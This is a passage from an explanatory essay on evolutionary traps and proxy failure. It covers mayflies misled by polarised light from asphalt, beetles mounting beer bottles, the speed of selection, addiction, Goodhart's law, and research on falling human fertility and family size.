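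To find out what attracted the insects, the researchers put sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a patch 10 centimetres square in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening in May 1996, 530 landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. The highest single count on the black plastic was 166.

Light reflected from a flat water surface tends to be horizontally polarised, meaning that it vibrates horizontally. About 55 per cent of the light from the black plastic was polarised, compared with 31 per cent for dry asphalt, 8 per cent for the white plastic and 3 per cent for the foil. Matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, but only 9 per cent of its light was polarised and it attracted very few mayflies. The sheets were equally warm, so temperature could not explain the difference. When the researchers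 held the black plastic upright, which made the polarisation vertical, the mayflies ignored it.

Mayflies apparently recognise water by its horizontally polarised light. In a real stream, ripples and light coming up from below the surface weaken this signal, so a smooth road can look more like water to a mayfly than the stream does. Eggs laid on the road are certainly lost. The evidence that mayflies prefer the road is less complete, because Kriska and colleagues did not count landings on the road and the stream side by side. Much of the stream also ran under trees, while mayflies mate under open sky. But even if mayflies were equally drawn to both, they would lose a great many eggs.

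Street lamps can make this worse. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes mayflies laying eggs in large numbers on a lit asphalt bridge over the Danube, and cites a count of 1.5 million mayflies in one night on a lit road elsewhere.

Traps can also involve the cues that animals use to time their reproduction. Lake sturgeon time their spawning by water temperature and the lunar cycle, and climate change has made these less reliable guides to good conditions for the young. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* combines decades of spawning records with experiments that exposed drifting larvae to predators. The experiments varied the number of larvae, the light at night and the temperature at which the eggs had developed, which affects the larvae's size. Larvae survived less often under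 the changed conditions that the fish now face. Larval survival measures the loss of fitness more directly than a count of fish would, but it is only one part of lifetime reproduction.

### Exaggerated stimuli

Kriska and colleagues call the light from asphalt a supernormal stimulus, one that produces a stronger response than the natural object it resembles. The term comes from the early study of animal behaviour. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Niko Tinbergen reported that oystercatchers, shorebirds that usually lay about three eggs, chose a clutch of five over one of three. When he offered them an egg the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's and one twice as long as a gull's, they mostly chose the largest.

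The explanation is probably the same as for sugar. A preference for larger eggs may have helped the birds to look after healthy ones, and it did no harm as long as no nest contained an egg far larger than normal. Such experiments demonstrate a preference, but they are evidence of an evolutionary trap only if the birds lose young because of it.

Australian jewel beetles are an example from outside the laboratory. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) retells how the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz came across male beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. They set out four of the short brown bottles (stubbies) on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and a total of six males mounted them. The males stayed until the researchers removed them, and one clung to his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

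Gwynne and Rentz thought that the shiny brown glass, with its rows of small bumps, resembled the wing cases of a female beetle. Their short report, published in 1983, is good evidence that the bottles attract males, but it doesn't show that males prefer bottles to live females, because they weren't offered both. It also doesn't show how much the species suffers. A male loses time trying to mate with a bottle, but if other males mate with the females he misses, there may be just as many young beetles the next year.

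### How fast selection can correct a motive

A trap should weaken over time if animals inherit different preferences and those with better ones leave more young. The breeder's equation gives the speed of this change:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the average trait value of the parents, weighted by how many offspring each leaves, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is roughly the share of that difference that offspring inherit. *R* is the resulting change in the population average over one generation.

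Suppose, for illustration, that the heritability of a liking for sugar is 0.3 and that parents like sugar 0.2 standard deviations less than the population average. The average liking then falls by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations per generation. If the level that best serves reproduction in the new environment is 2 standard deviations below the starting average, reaching it takes about 33 generations at this rate. That is about 33 years for an insect that breeds once a year, and more than 800 years for people, at 25 years per generation.

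Even this may be too fast, because selection usually weakens as a trait approaches its best level. If *S* is always a tenth of the remaining distance, the population covers only 3 per cent of that distance in each generation. After 33 generations it still has about 0.73 standard deviations to go, and it needs about 98 generations to cover 95 per cent of the original distance. If the best level keeps falling by 0.06 standard deviations per generation, the population ends up a constant 2 standard deviations behind.

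Selection can also change a trait only if some of the differences in it are inherited. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, selected spider mites for ten generations according to which host plant they chose. With the figures above, a trait would have moved 0.6 standard deviations in that time, but the mites' choice did not evolve. They kept their initial preference for cucumber over tomato, although cucumber had become the worse choice by the end. A heritability close to zero would explain this, since *R* is then close to zero however strong the selection.

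Human tastes may be even slower to change if the illnesses caused by overeating mostly begin after people have had their children. Selection may still have acted against the taste for alcohol. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, mentions a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations and suggests that selection may have favoured it for this reason. The gene could also have spread for another reason.

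### Modern food

*Evolution of the polycrisis* points out that scientists usually speak of "traps" in other animals but of "evolutionary mismatch" in people. The paper treats overconsumption of sugar as a trap, and suggests that avoiding the word "trap" for humans may have kept researchers from looking closely at the cues involved.

Those cues are not always obvious. In a 2019 study by Kevin Hall and colleagues, 20 adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, and they lost about as much on the minimally processed diet. Sweetness probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the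 meals offered equal amounts of sugar and people rated the two diets as about equally pleasant.

This is only half of the evidence required to identify a trap in animals. The participants ate more of one kind of food when they could eat freely, but gaining weight does not necessarily mean having fewer children. It can greatly affect a person's health with little effect on fitness.

Artificial sweeteners taste sweet without supplying much energy because receptors on the tongue respond to any molecule that fits them well enough. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of aspartame, which is about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugar. An animal short of food would be worse off choosing aspartame over fruit, but a person on a diet deliberately uses the mismatch between sweetness and energy to avoid calories. John and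 colleagues add that using too much aspartame can cause problems of its own.

### Addictive drugs

A drug can be rewarding without providing anything the body needs. Many addictive drugs act on the dopamine system. According to John and colleagues, this makes the brain overvalue the drug and everything connected with it, makes other activities seem less worthwhile, and reduces the brain's sensitivity, so the user needs larger doses. Some users neglect their health and the people around them. But most people who could take such drugs don't, partly because of laws and social pressure.

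Businesses create some of this pressure on human motives. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, argues that companies now produce and market "super-addictive" goods on an unprecedented scale. The reward system evolved where resources were limited, Sacco writes, so it has no good defence against rewards that people can pursue without end. In the sugar example, a seller would earn more the further the customer went beyond 5 units. Sacco gives no measurements of the harm these products do, which probably varies widely between them.

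Ainslie objects that the usual account of addiction does not explain how addiction differs from ordinary choice. People work for drugs and for food through the same reward process. Saying that drugs lower fitness does not explain the difference, because by that test birth control would count as a failure too. Ainslie proposes that addictions differ from other goals only in that the preference for the drug is temporary.

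Hyperbolic discounting can cause temporary preferences. Suppose a person values a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away at *A*/(1 + *D*). A drug is worth 5 when they take it, and abstaining is worth 10 three days later. Ten days before the opportunity, the drug is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and abstaining is worth 10/14, or about 0.71, so they plan to abstain. Their preference reverses two days before the opportunity, and when the drug is in front of them, it is worth 5 and abstaining only 10/4, or 2.5. With exponential discounting, which reduces the value by the same percentage for each day of delay, their preference would never reverse. Ainslie also mentions a second possible cause, a burst of appetite that people fail to anticipate.

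On this view, whether the drug is a problem depends on the person's own lasting preferences, not on their number of descendants. This fits the experience of people who try to quit and fail. It is less convincing for a heavy smoker who has never wanted to stop. By Ainslie's test, that smoker's liking for cigarettes is an ordinary goal, even if it is very likely to shorten their life.

### Does pursuing a proxy weaken it?

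John and colleagues regard bad diets and addictions as cases of a more general phenomenon they call proxy failure. They open with an example from Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial government wanted fewer rats, so it paid a bounty for dead ones and later for their tails. People began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, which could then breed, and some people farmed rats for the money. The number of tails was a plausible measure of success until people could earn money from it.

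The general claim is that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, it creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. For this to happen, the proxy must have consequences for whoever or whatever produces it, and there must be ways of producing it that are partly independent of the goal. Those ways are often easier, and sooner or later somebody finds them. They can also evolve without anyone looking for them. In some fish, females prefer redder males, probably because red pigments from food are a sign of a male's condition. Males of some species have evolved other pigments that look similar and may be easier to produce.

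Pressure does not always lead to failure. Females that choose poor mates leave fewer young, so selection on females limits how misleading a signal can become. John and colleagues also acknowledge that their claim that failure is more likely in more complex systems still needs rigorous testing.

In response to their critics, they distinguished open proxy failure, in which outside causes make a proxy poor, from closed proxy failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. Many evolutionary traps involve open failure. Nobody built roads to attract mayflies, and the roads would reflect polarised light even if no mayfly had ever landed on one. A chimpanzee does not make fruit less nutritious by looking for sweetness. Drugs and confectionery are closer to the closed kind, because sellers look for products that people will keep buying. The general claim is therefore more convincing for motives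 that others can exploit than for motives as a whole.

A weaker link between proxy and goal is not always harmful either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect depends on how often extreme errors occur in the proxy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors whose size is related to the goal. It defines the proxy as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error, and examines what happens to *G* when only cases with very high *M* are kept.

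Suppose the sweetness of a food, *M*, equals its nutritional value, *G*, plus an independent error. Value and error both follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for value and 1 for error. Over all foods, the correlation between sweetness and value is about 0.89.

| Foods considered | Correlation of sweetness with value | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0 |
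| Sweetest 2.3% | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Sweetest 0.13% | 0.47 | 5.9 |

The correlation keeps falling as the animal becomes more selective, but its food keeps getting better. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. The average *G* can fall instead if huge errors are fairly common and go with low values of *G*. In one version of their strong case, once the required level of *M* is high enough, doubling it cuts the average *G* to about a quarter. A drug resembles this case because it can be more rewarding than any food but has no nutritional value.

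The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a different source of harm. It examines a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell designed for AI systems, in which the proxy includes only some of the things that matter. If resources are limited, maximising the proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level.

One can apply Neth's main example to diet. Suppose the benefit of a diet is *x* + *y*, where *x* is sugar and *y* is everything else the animal needs, and the animal has only enough time and energy for combinations where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. An animal that cares only about sugar ends up with *y* = 0 and *x* at about 4.25. If it started with 3 of each, its benefit falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its benefit rises from 4 to 4.25, but a balanced diet could have given it about 6.6.

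Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition under which pursuing the proxy becomes harmful. Neth objects that this condition guarantees a loss only if the neglected things can fall low enough, and that it wrongly excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's simpler condition is that the animal starts with some of a neglected thing, and that losing all of it would leave the animal worse off than before, whatever it gained elsewhere. The first animal meets this condition and the second does not.

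Neth's result describes only the end point of the pursuit, which an animal may never reach. Real animals also have more than one motive. A chimpanzee that has eaten its fill of figs will look for something else long before the rest of its diet falls to zero.

### When learning helps

Learning can get an animal out of a trap if the bad result comes soon enough and still feels bad. Rats, for example, readily link tastes with illness, which can protect them from baits their ancestors never encountered. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one chance to respond in its lifetime. When a mayfly lays her eggs on a road, they die too late for her to learn from the mistake.

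Checking several cues can help an animal even without learning, because it is then fooled only if all of them are misleading. *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?* describes how fish can reject plastic particles by sight, smell or feel in the mouth, but are more likely to be deceived by particles that share more cues with their prey. Some water insects leave an unsuitable surface soon after landing on it, but Kriska and colleagues never saw their mayflies do this. They suggest that the polarised light was strong enough to override the mayflies' other senses.

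When an organism finds something harmful rewarding, learning makes the problem worse. Someone who learns where to buy a drug and how to hide it will take more of it. Animals can also learn the wrong lesson from their early lives or from each other. Many animals prefer places like the one where they grew up, so those raised in poor habitat may look for more of it. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were there. Adults were presumably a good sign of suitable habitat when a reef that had supported them would also support the young.

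Habits raise a similar problem, since an animal that has stopped paying attention may miss a change. *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* describes simulations in which 4,000 foragers chose among eight foods and the environment changed after 500 trials. The foragers had formed habits by then, but they broke them and began exploring again. They could do so because a reliable cue signaled the change, whereas real animals often get no such cue when their environment changes.

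### Motives that still work

Many evolved motives still work well in environments different from those in which they evolved. Kacelnik's starlings foraged efficiently from a mealworm dispenser, though their ancestors had never seen one, and the worms still fed their chicks. Pain makes people let go of a hot pan, just as it would have made their ancestors drop a burning branch.

It is hard to say how common traps are. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* describes a bird that chooses its habitat badly, but notes that many studies support the usual assumption that animals can judge habitat quality. Researchers looking for traps go where animals seem to be in trouble, so a long list of traps does not show that most cues have failed.

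A motive also tends to be safer when the environment changes if ancestors sometimes had the chance to overindulge it. A person with a kitchen tap could drink far too much water, but almost always stops in time. Rivers and lakes have always held more water than an animal could safely drink, so selection could act against animals that did not stop in time. Unlimited sugar was much rarer, so selection against eating too much of it was probably weaker.

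## Human family size and the desire for children

Having a small family is the most cited human example of motives leading people to act against their fitness, because it affects reproduction directly. A bad diet, by comparison, can ruin a person's health without changing how many children they have.

Demographers measure family size by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Most countries need a rate of about 2.1 to keep their populations steady without immigration, and more than half of all countries are below that, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the US rate has reached a record low of 1.6. IntelliNews' *Global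 fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and that its government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for a single year.

Humanity may already be having too few children to replace itself. The UN's baseline projection for 2026 is 2.23 children per woman. In *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate that replacement requires about 2.2, because more children die young in some countries and the ratio of boys to girls varies. They think the true fertility rate is probably below that.

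In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) wrote that the central assumption of sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, was that individuals use favourable conditions to leave more copies of their genes. But in modern urban societies, richer and more successful people tended to have fewer children. Vining found the opposite only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and complained that sociobiologists cited those generations most often.

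One puzzle is that fertility fell while incomes rose. Rayo and Robson take this as evidence that people want things besides offspring and will give up some offspring to get them. Another puzzle is that, within a country, the rich do not have many more children than the poor, though they could afford to.

The second pattern is less regular than Vining suggested, especially for men. In Chile, women of higher social position had fewer children, according to *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*. But Liu and Lummaa (2013) found that selection still favoured high status among Finnish men during the country's fertility decline. The gap in number of children between high- and low-status men shrank, but selection depends on relative numbers. If high-status men go from 5 children to 2.5 and low-status men from 4 to 2, the gap halves, but high-status men still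 have 25 per cent more children.

### Contraception, investment and imitation

The simplest explanation for smaller families is that contraception separated sex from birth. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for the babies that followed would have had plenty of children without planning to. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls this adaptive lag, meaning that natural selection has not had time to adapt behavior to a new technology. If this explanation is right, people should pursue sex and status much as before, and only the number of births should have changed.

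Contraception does not easily explain when family sizes changed. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) reports that fertility began to fall in France at the start of the nineteenth century and in most of Europe and North America between 1880 and 1920, long before the contraceptive pill. American fertility then rose from the mid-1930s to a peak in the late 1950s, although couples still knew how to avoid having children. Many people evidently wanted small families before modern contraception made them much easier to have.

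A second explanation is that parents have fewer children so that they can give more to each one. The National Academies' *Offspring* (2003) describes the economists' version, in which parents choose the number of children (*N*), their average quality (*Q*), such as their health and schooling, and everything else they spend time and money on. If parents spend the same amount on each child, the total cost of children is proportional to *N* × *Q*, so the more schooling parents want for each child, the more another child costs. Evolutionary researchers try to explain where the parents' preferences came from, which economists take as given.

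An invented example shows how the best family size can change. Suppose parents divide 12 units of food and care equally among their children. In the past, a child who received *i* units survived to adulthood with probability *i*²/(*i*² + 4). Today, 99 per cent survive however much they receive.

| Children born | Units for each | Survivors in the past | Survivors today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
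| 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.4 | 11.9 |

In the past, parents who had six children left the most descendants. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a creature that reproduced as fast as it could would do worse than one that reproduced more slowly, because births are hard on the mother and siblings compete for what their parents provide. Today that competition no longer kills children, so parents who wanted the most descendants would have as many children as possible.

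Kaplan and colleagues think that people respond to wealth and status, which among foragers predicted whether children would survive and reproduce. Selection therefore favoured parents who balanced the number of children against these advantages. Now the advantages can grow almost without limit. According to Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), American men who had been to graduate school earned about 2.3 times as much as those with only elementary schooling in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much by 1990. Parents therefore invest more in each child, although the children would survive with much less. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children in modern economies no longer help to produce the family's food, and that fewer relatives are available to help raise them.

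Family size also used to depend partly on physiology. A forager's wealth was mostly food, and a well-fed woman conceives more easily, as the Kibale chimpanzees do in good fruit seasons. Money in a bank account has no such effect on ovulation, so it leads to children only if its owner decides to have them.

Other researchers accept the trade-off but think that small families eventually leave more descendants because wealth passes down the generations. The two versions make opposite predictions about the number of grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so researchers can use family records to decide between them.

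The third explanation is that people copy the families around them. In a small community, people talk mostly to relatives, who have a genetic interest in each other's children and may encourage each other to have them. In a city, people talk mostly to non-relatives, who have no such interest. Even a slight bias could add up, since an ideal family size that fell by 1 per cent a year would halve in about 70 years. If people do copy each other, small families should spread along lines of communication, even between places with similar incomes. In 2012 Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea reported that Brazilian women had fewer children in areas that received the Globo television network, whose soap operas mostly featured small families. Imitation can explain how small families become normal, but not why the first ones appeared.

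Recent data do not fit any of these explanations neatly. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick compared fertility in 236 countries since 1950. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they report that fertility has fallen mostly outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, and that none of the usual mechanisms can account for this. These findings cast doubt on the prediction of Kaplan and colleagues, who had expected below-replacement fertility mainly among the most educated, because they spend so long studying and choosing a partner that some run out of time. However, educated women already had small families, so their fertility had less room to fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easier, which is fairly close to the second explanation.

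### Status and sex in Quebec

If contraception removed the link between status and number of children, high-status men should still have more sex than other men. Pérusse (1993) tested this prediction in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, using a representative sample of French-Canadian men. The men's status did not correlate with the number of children they had. Pérusse then used their sexual activity to estimate their potential fertility, roughly the number of conceptions they could have expected without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in this measure.

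Monogamy, like contraception, can limit how many children a man has. If each encounter has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a pregnancy, a man who has sex with one woman 104 times in a year has about an 88 per cent chance of making her pregnant. If he divides the same number of encounters equally between two women, he can expect 1.3 pregnancies. Pérusse concludes that status would still bring men substantially more children if it weren't for contraception and monogamy.

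This is good evidence that men's motives still lead to behaviour that would once have produced children. The estimate of potential fertility is more doubtful, because people would behave differently without contraception. A man with several girlfriends might have fewer if each affair were likely to produce a child. The study also provides no evidence about women, who gain far fewer extra children from extra partners. Nor can it explain why a married couple who love their two children decide against a third.

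### What happened to the descendants of small families

Kaplan and colleagues studied the trade-off by interviewing 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993, including 1,325 at greater length. Their 1995 analysis found that men from small families did not have more surviving descendants than men from large ones, so their parents had not gained grandchildren by having fewer children.

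There were two reasons to want a better test. Kaplan and colleagues call their sample representative, but *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) describes it as an opportunistic sample of men at service stations. The benefits of wealth might also build up slowly and appear only in later generations.

Goodman and colleagues followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. The original cohort had 1.7 children on average, and their parents had 3.2.

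Growing up in a small family helped the people born in the hospital. Those from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, were more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The benefit was largest in families that were already well off, and some of it lasted into later generations. The size of the original family explained 2.0 per cent of the differences in education among the people born in the hospital, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

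Coming from a small family did not lead to more descendants. The children and grandchildren of people from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry before 40, and they had no more children of their own.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's fitness from their living descendants. They took each descendant's reproductive value, here the number of further children expected of someone of that age, sex and family size, multiplied it by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. For example, a daughter who can expect one more child adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and two grandsons who can expect two each add 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1, for a total of 1.5.

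The number of grandchildren a person had rose in a straight line with their number of children, and the line did not flatten even for the largest families. Someone with a small family would find it hard to have as many grandchildren as someone with a large one. If people with four children have grandchildren at the average rate of 1.8 per child, they have 7.2 grandchildren. Someone with two children would need 3.6 grandchildren per child to match that.

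The number of children also correlated at 0.84 with estimated fitness, so counting offspring, the usual measure of fitness, works well in this population.

The straight line could be partly misleading, because healthy people with happy marriages may both have more children and raise them better, which would hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. But the hidden disadvantage would have to be enormous for two children to be best for fitness. The study covers one part of one country with a generous welfare state, but it is strong evidence against the claim that small families lead to more descendants in the long run. It supports Kaplan's view that parents pursue their children's success even though that success no longer leads to more descendants.

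### Where wealth still brings children

In small-scale societies, what people want matches what increases their fitness much more closely. Turke and Betzig (1985) took a census of the 446 residents of Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll where people lived by fishing and growing taro and breadfruit. The islanders valued wealth and high position and sought them whenever they could. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* lists Ifaluk among many traditional populations where wealth or status is associated with having more children, particularly for men. Other studies have found no such link or a negative one.

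*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* combined results from foragers, herders and farmers, and found a modest overall correlation of about 0.19 between a man's status and his reproductive success. Status seems to help a man mainly by allowing him to marry a younger wife and recruit allies, according to research described in Estrada (2010), *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*.

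The spacing of births is a more demanding test, because a woman can have them too close together as well as too far apart. Among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, the average gap after a surviving child was 48 months. One analysis found that this gap produced the most surviving offspring, though others have criticised the analysis. A similar analysis of the Ache of Paraguay found that their gaps were longer than optimal. Kaplan and Lancaster explain that such results are hard to interpret because, if healthier women have babies closer together and lose fewer of them, short gaps will look safer than they are for the average woman. Church records from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland give clearer signs that having more children has a drawback. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used these records to follow families over three generations and found a trade-off between how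 many children a woman had and how well those children reproduced.

The link between wealth and reproduction may have begun to weaken well before modern cities. Some African herders, who pay for wives with livestock, seem to marry fewer wives than they could afford so that each child inherits more. Landowning families in Europe later left the estate to one child and sent others to monasteries and nunneries. Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that both practices may have reduced the number of descendants. Both involved wealth that people could store outside their bodies and pass on, and neither required modern contraception or a labour market that rewards degrees.

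The people of Ifaluk wanted wealth and position, which happened to go with having children where they lived. That does not mean they were trying to maximise their fitness. A Swedish couple saving for their only child's education may have much the same desire for wealth and position.

### Do people want children?

Many people want children intensely before they have any, and some go through years of fertility treatment to have one. So affection for babies and sexual desire cannot be the only relevant motives today. It is harder to tell whether selection produced the desire for children or people learn it from those around them.

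Selection for a desire to have children would have been weaker when births followed from sex anyway. A woman who never thought about having children would still have had them, and her affection for them once they were born would have helped keep them alive. But people always had some control over how many children they raised. They could abstain from sex, marry late or abandon a newborn, as many parents did in ancient Europe. Someone who wanted children would have been less likely to do these things, so the desire could have given some reproductive advantage.

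Adoption does not show that people have a desire for children separate from a love of babies, because someone who only loves babies might also adopt. It would be better evidence if people who had little contact with babies and felt no pressure to become parents still longed for children, but such people are hard to find.

The number of children people want has changed too fast for genetic change to explain it. Kaplan and colleagues describe it falling to about two within a few generations. The sugar example suggests one possible explanation.

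People whose children kept arriving did not need to go on wanting more, just as an animal that never found much sugar did not need to know when to stop eating it. A desire for children that faded after the first or second would have reduced their reproductive success only slightly. The reduction is much larger now that a third child is usually born only if somebody wants one.

### Selection on family size today

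When people can largely choose how many children to have, those who want more will tend to have more. If the difference in desire is partly genetic, the desire for more children should become more common over generations. The speed of this change depends on the heritability of family size, which seems to be low. In 2015 Felix Tropf and colleagues used DNA from 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands to estimate that common genetic variants account for about 10 per cent of the differences in number of children and 15 per cent of the differences in age at first birth. Twin studies usually give higher figures.

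Suppose people have two children on average, with a variance of 2. Large families supply more of the next generation, so the average child's parents have had three children, one more than the average adult. If the heritability of family size is 0.1, the breeder's equation predicts that the next generation will have 0.1 more children each, if nothing else changes. At that rate, adding one child per family would take ten generations. The world average fell by about one child between 1990 and 2024, little more than one generation.

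Selection could still matter in the long run, because fertility cannot fall forever, while the genetic effect could keep accumulating. But genes associated with large families in one period may not be in the next. The Uppsala records also suggest that people from large families do not reliably have large families themselves. After Goodman and colleagues adjusted for social position and other differences at birth, people from families of seven or more had only about 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

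Selection may also favour other traits that would work as well as a desire for children, such as carelessness with contraception or an inclination to start early. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues reported in 2011 that women's average age at first birth on the Quebec island of Île aux Coudres fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, and they attributed much of the change to genes. Goodman and colleagues note that modern populations also seem to be under selection for earlier first births.

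In a shrinking population, however, people who have children earlier gain an advantage only if they also have more of them. If every couple has 1.6 children, each generation of a family line is 80 per cent the size of the last. After 120 years, a line with a new generation every 24 years is down to 33 per cent of its original size, while one with a new generation every 30 years is at 41 per cent.

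### People who aim for many descendants

A few people have had very large numbers of children, and some may have been trying to. Kaplan and Lancaster cite records of royal harems with 4,000 to 16,000 women in India and 10,000 in China, where the rulers' households controlled access to the women in ways that favoured conception. But a man would need 27 years to spend one night with each of 10,000 wives. Harems of that size must also have served other purposes, such as displaying power or keeping the women from rivals.

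Sperm donation now lets ordinary men have many descendants with much less effort. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. If most men wanted descendants above all, clinics would turn away crowds of volunteers and men would pay to donate, but most men never consider donating. Even prolific donors may care more about helping childless couples or about the money than about having descendants.

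Some religious communities have very large families without anyone calculating fitness. In the mid-twentieth century, married women among the Hutterites, a farming people in North America, had about ten children each. They followed a religious rule against birth control. Where nearly all children survive, following that rule produces about as many descendants as deliberately trying to maximise them would.

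Someone who adopted fitness as an explicit goal could use it to make a few large decisions. They would know that contraception prevents births and that a healthy baby in a rich country will almost certainly grow up. The straight line in the Uppsala data means that having another child would serve this goal at almost any family size. A !Kung woman with the same goal would have found it harder to decide when to have another baby, because having one too soon might have endangered the one she was carrying on her back. Even anthropologists with detailed records still disagree about the best gap between births. The goal is therefore easier to act on now than it was when human motives evolved.

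Even if people wanted as many descendants as possible, other motives would still have to prompt most of what they do as parents. A parent with ten children has to notice which one is feverish and get up when the baby cries, and affection and worry prompt this sooner than thoughts of great-grandchildren would.
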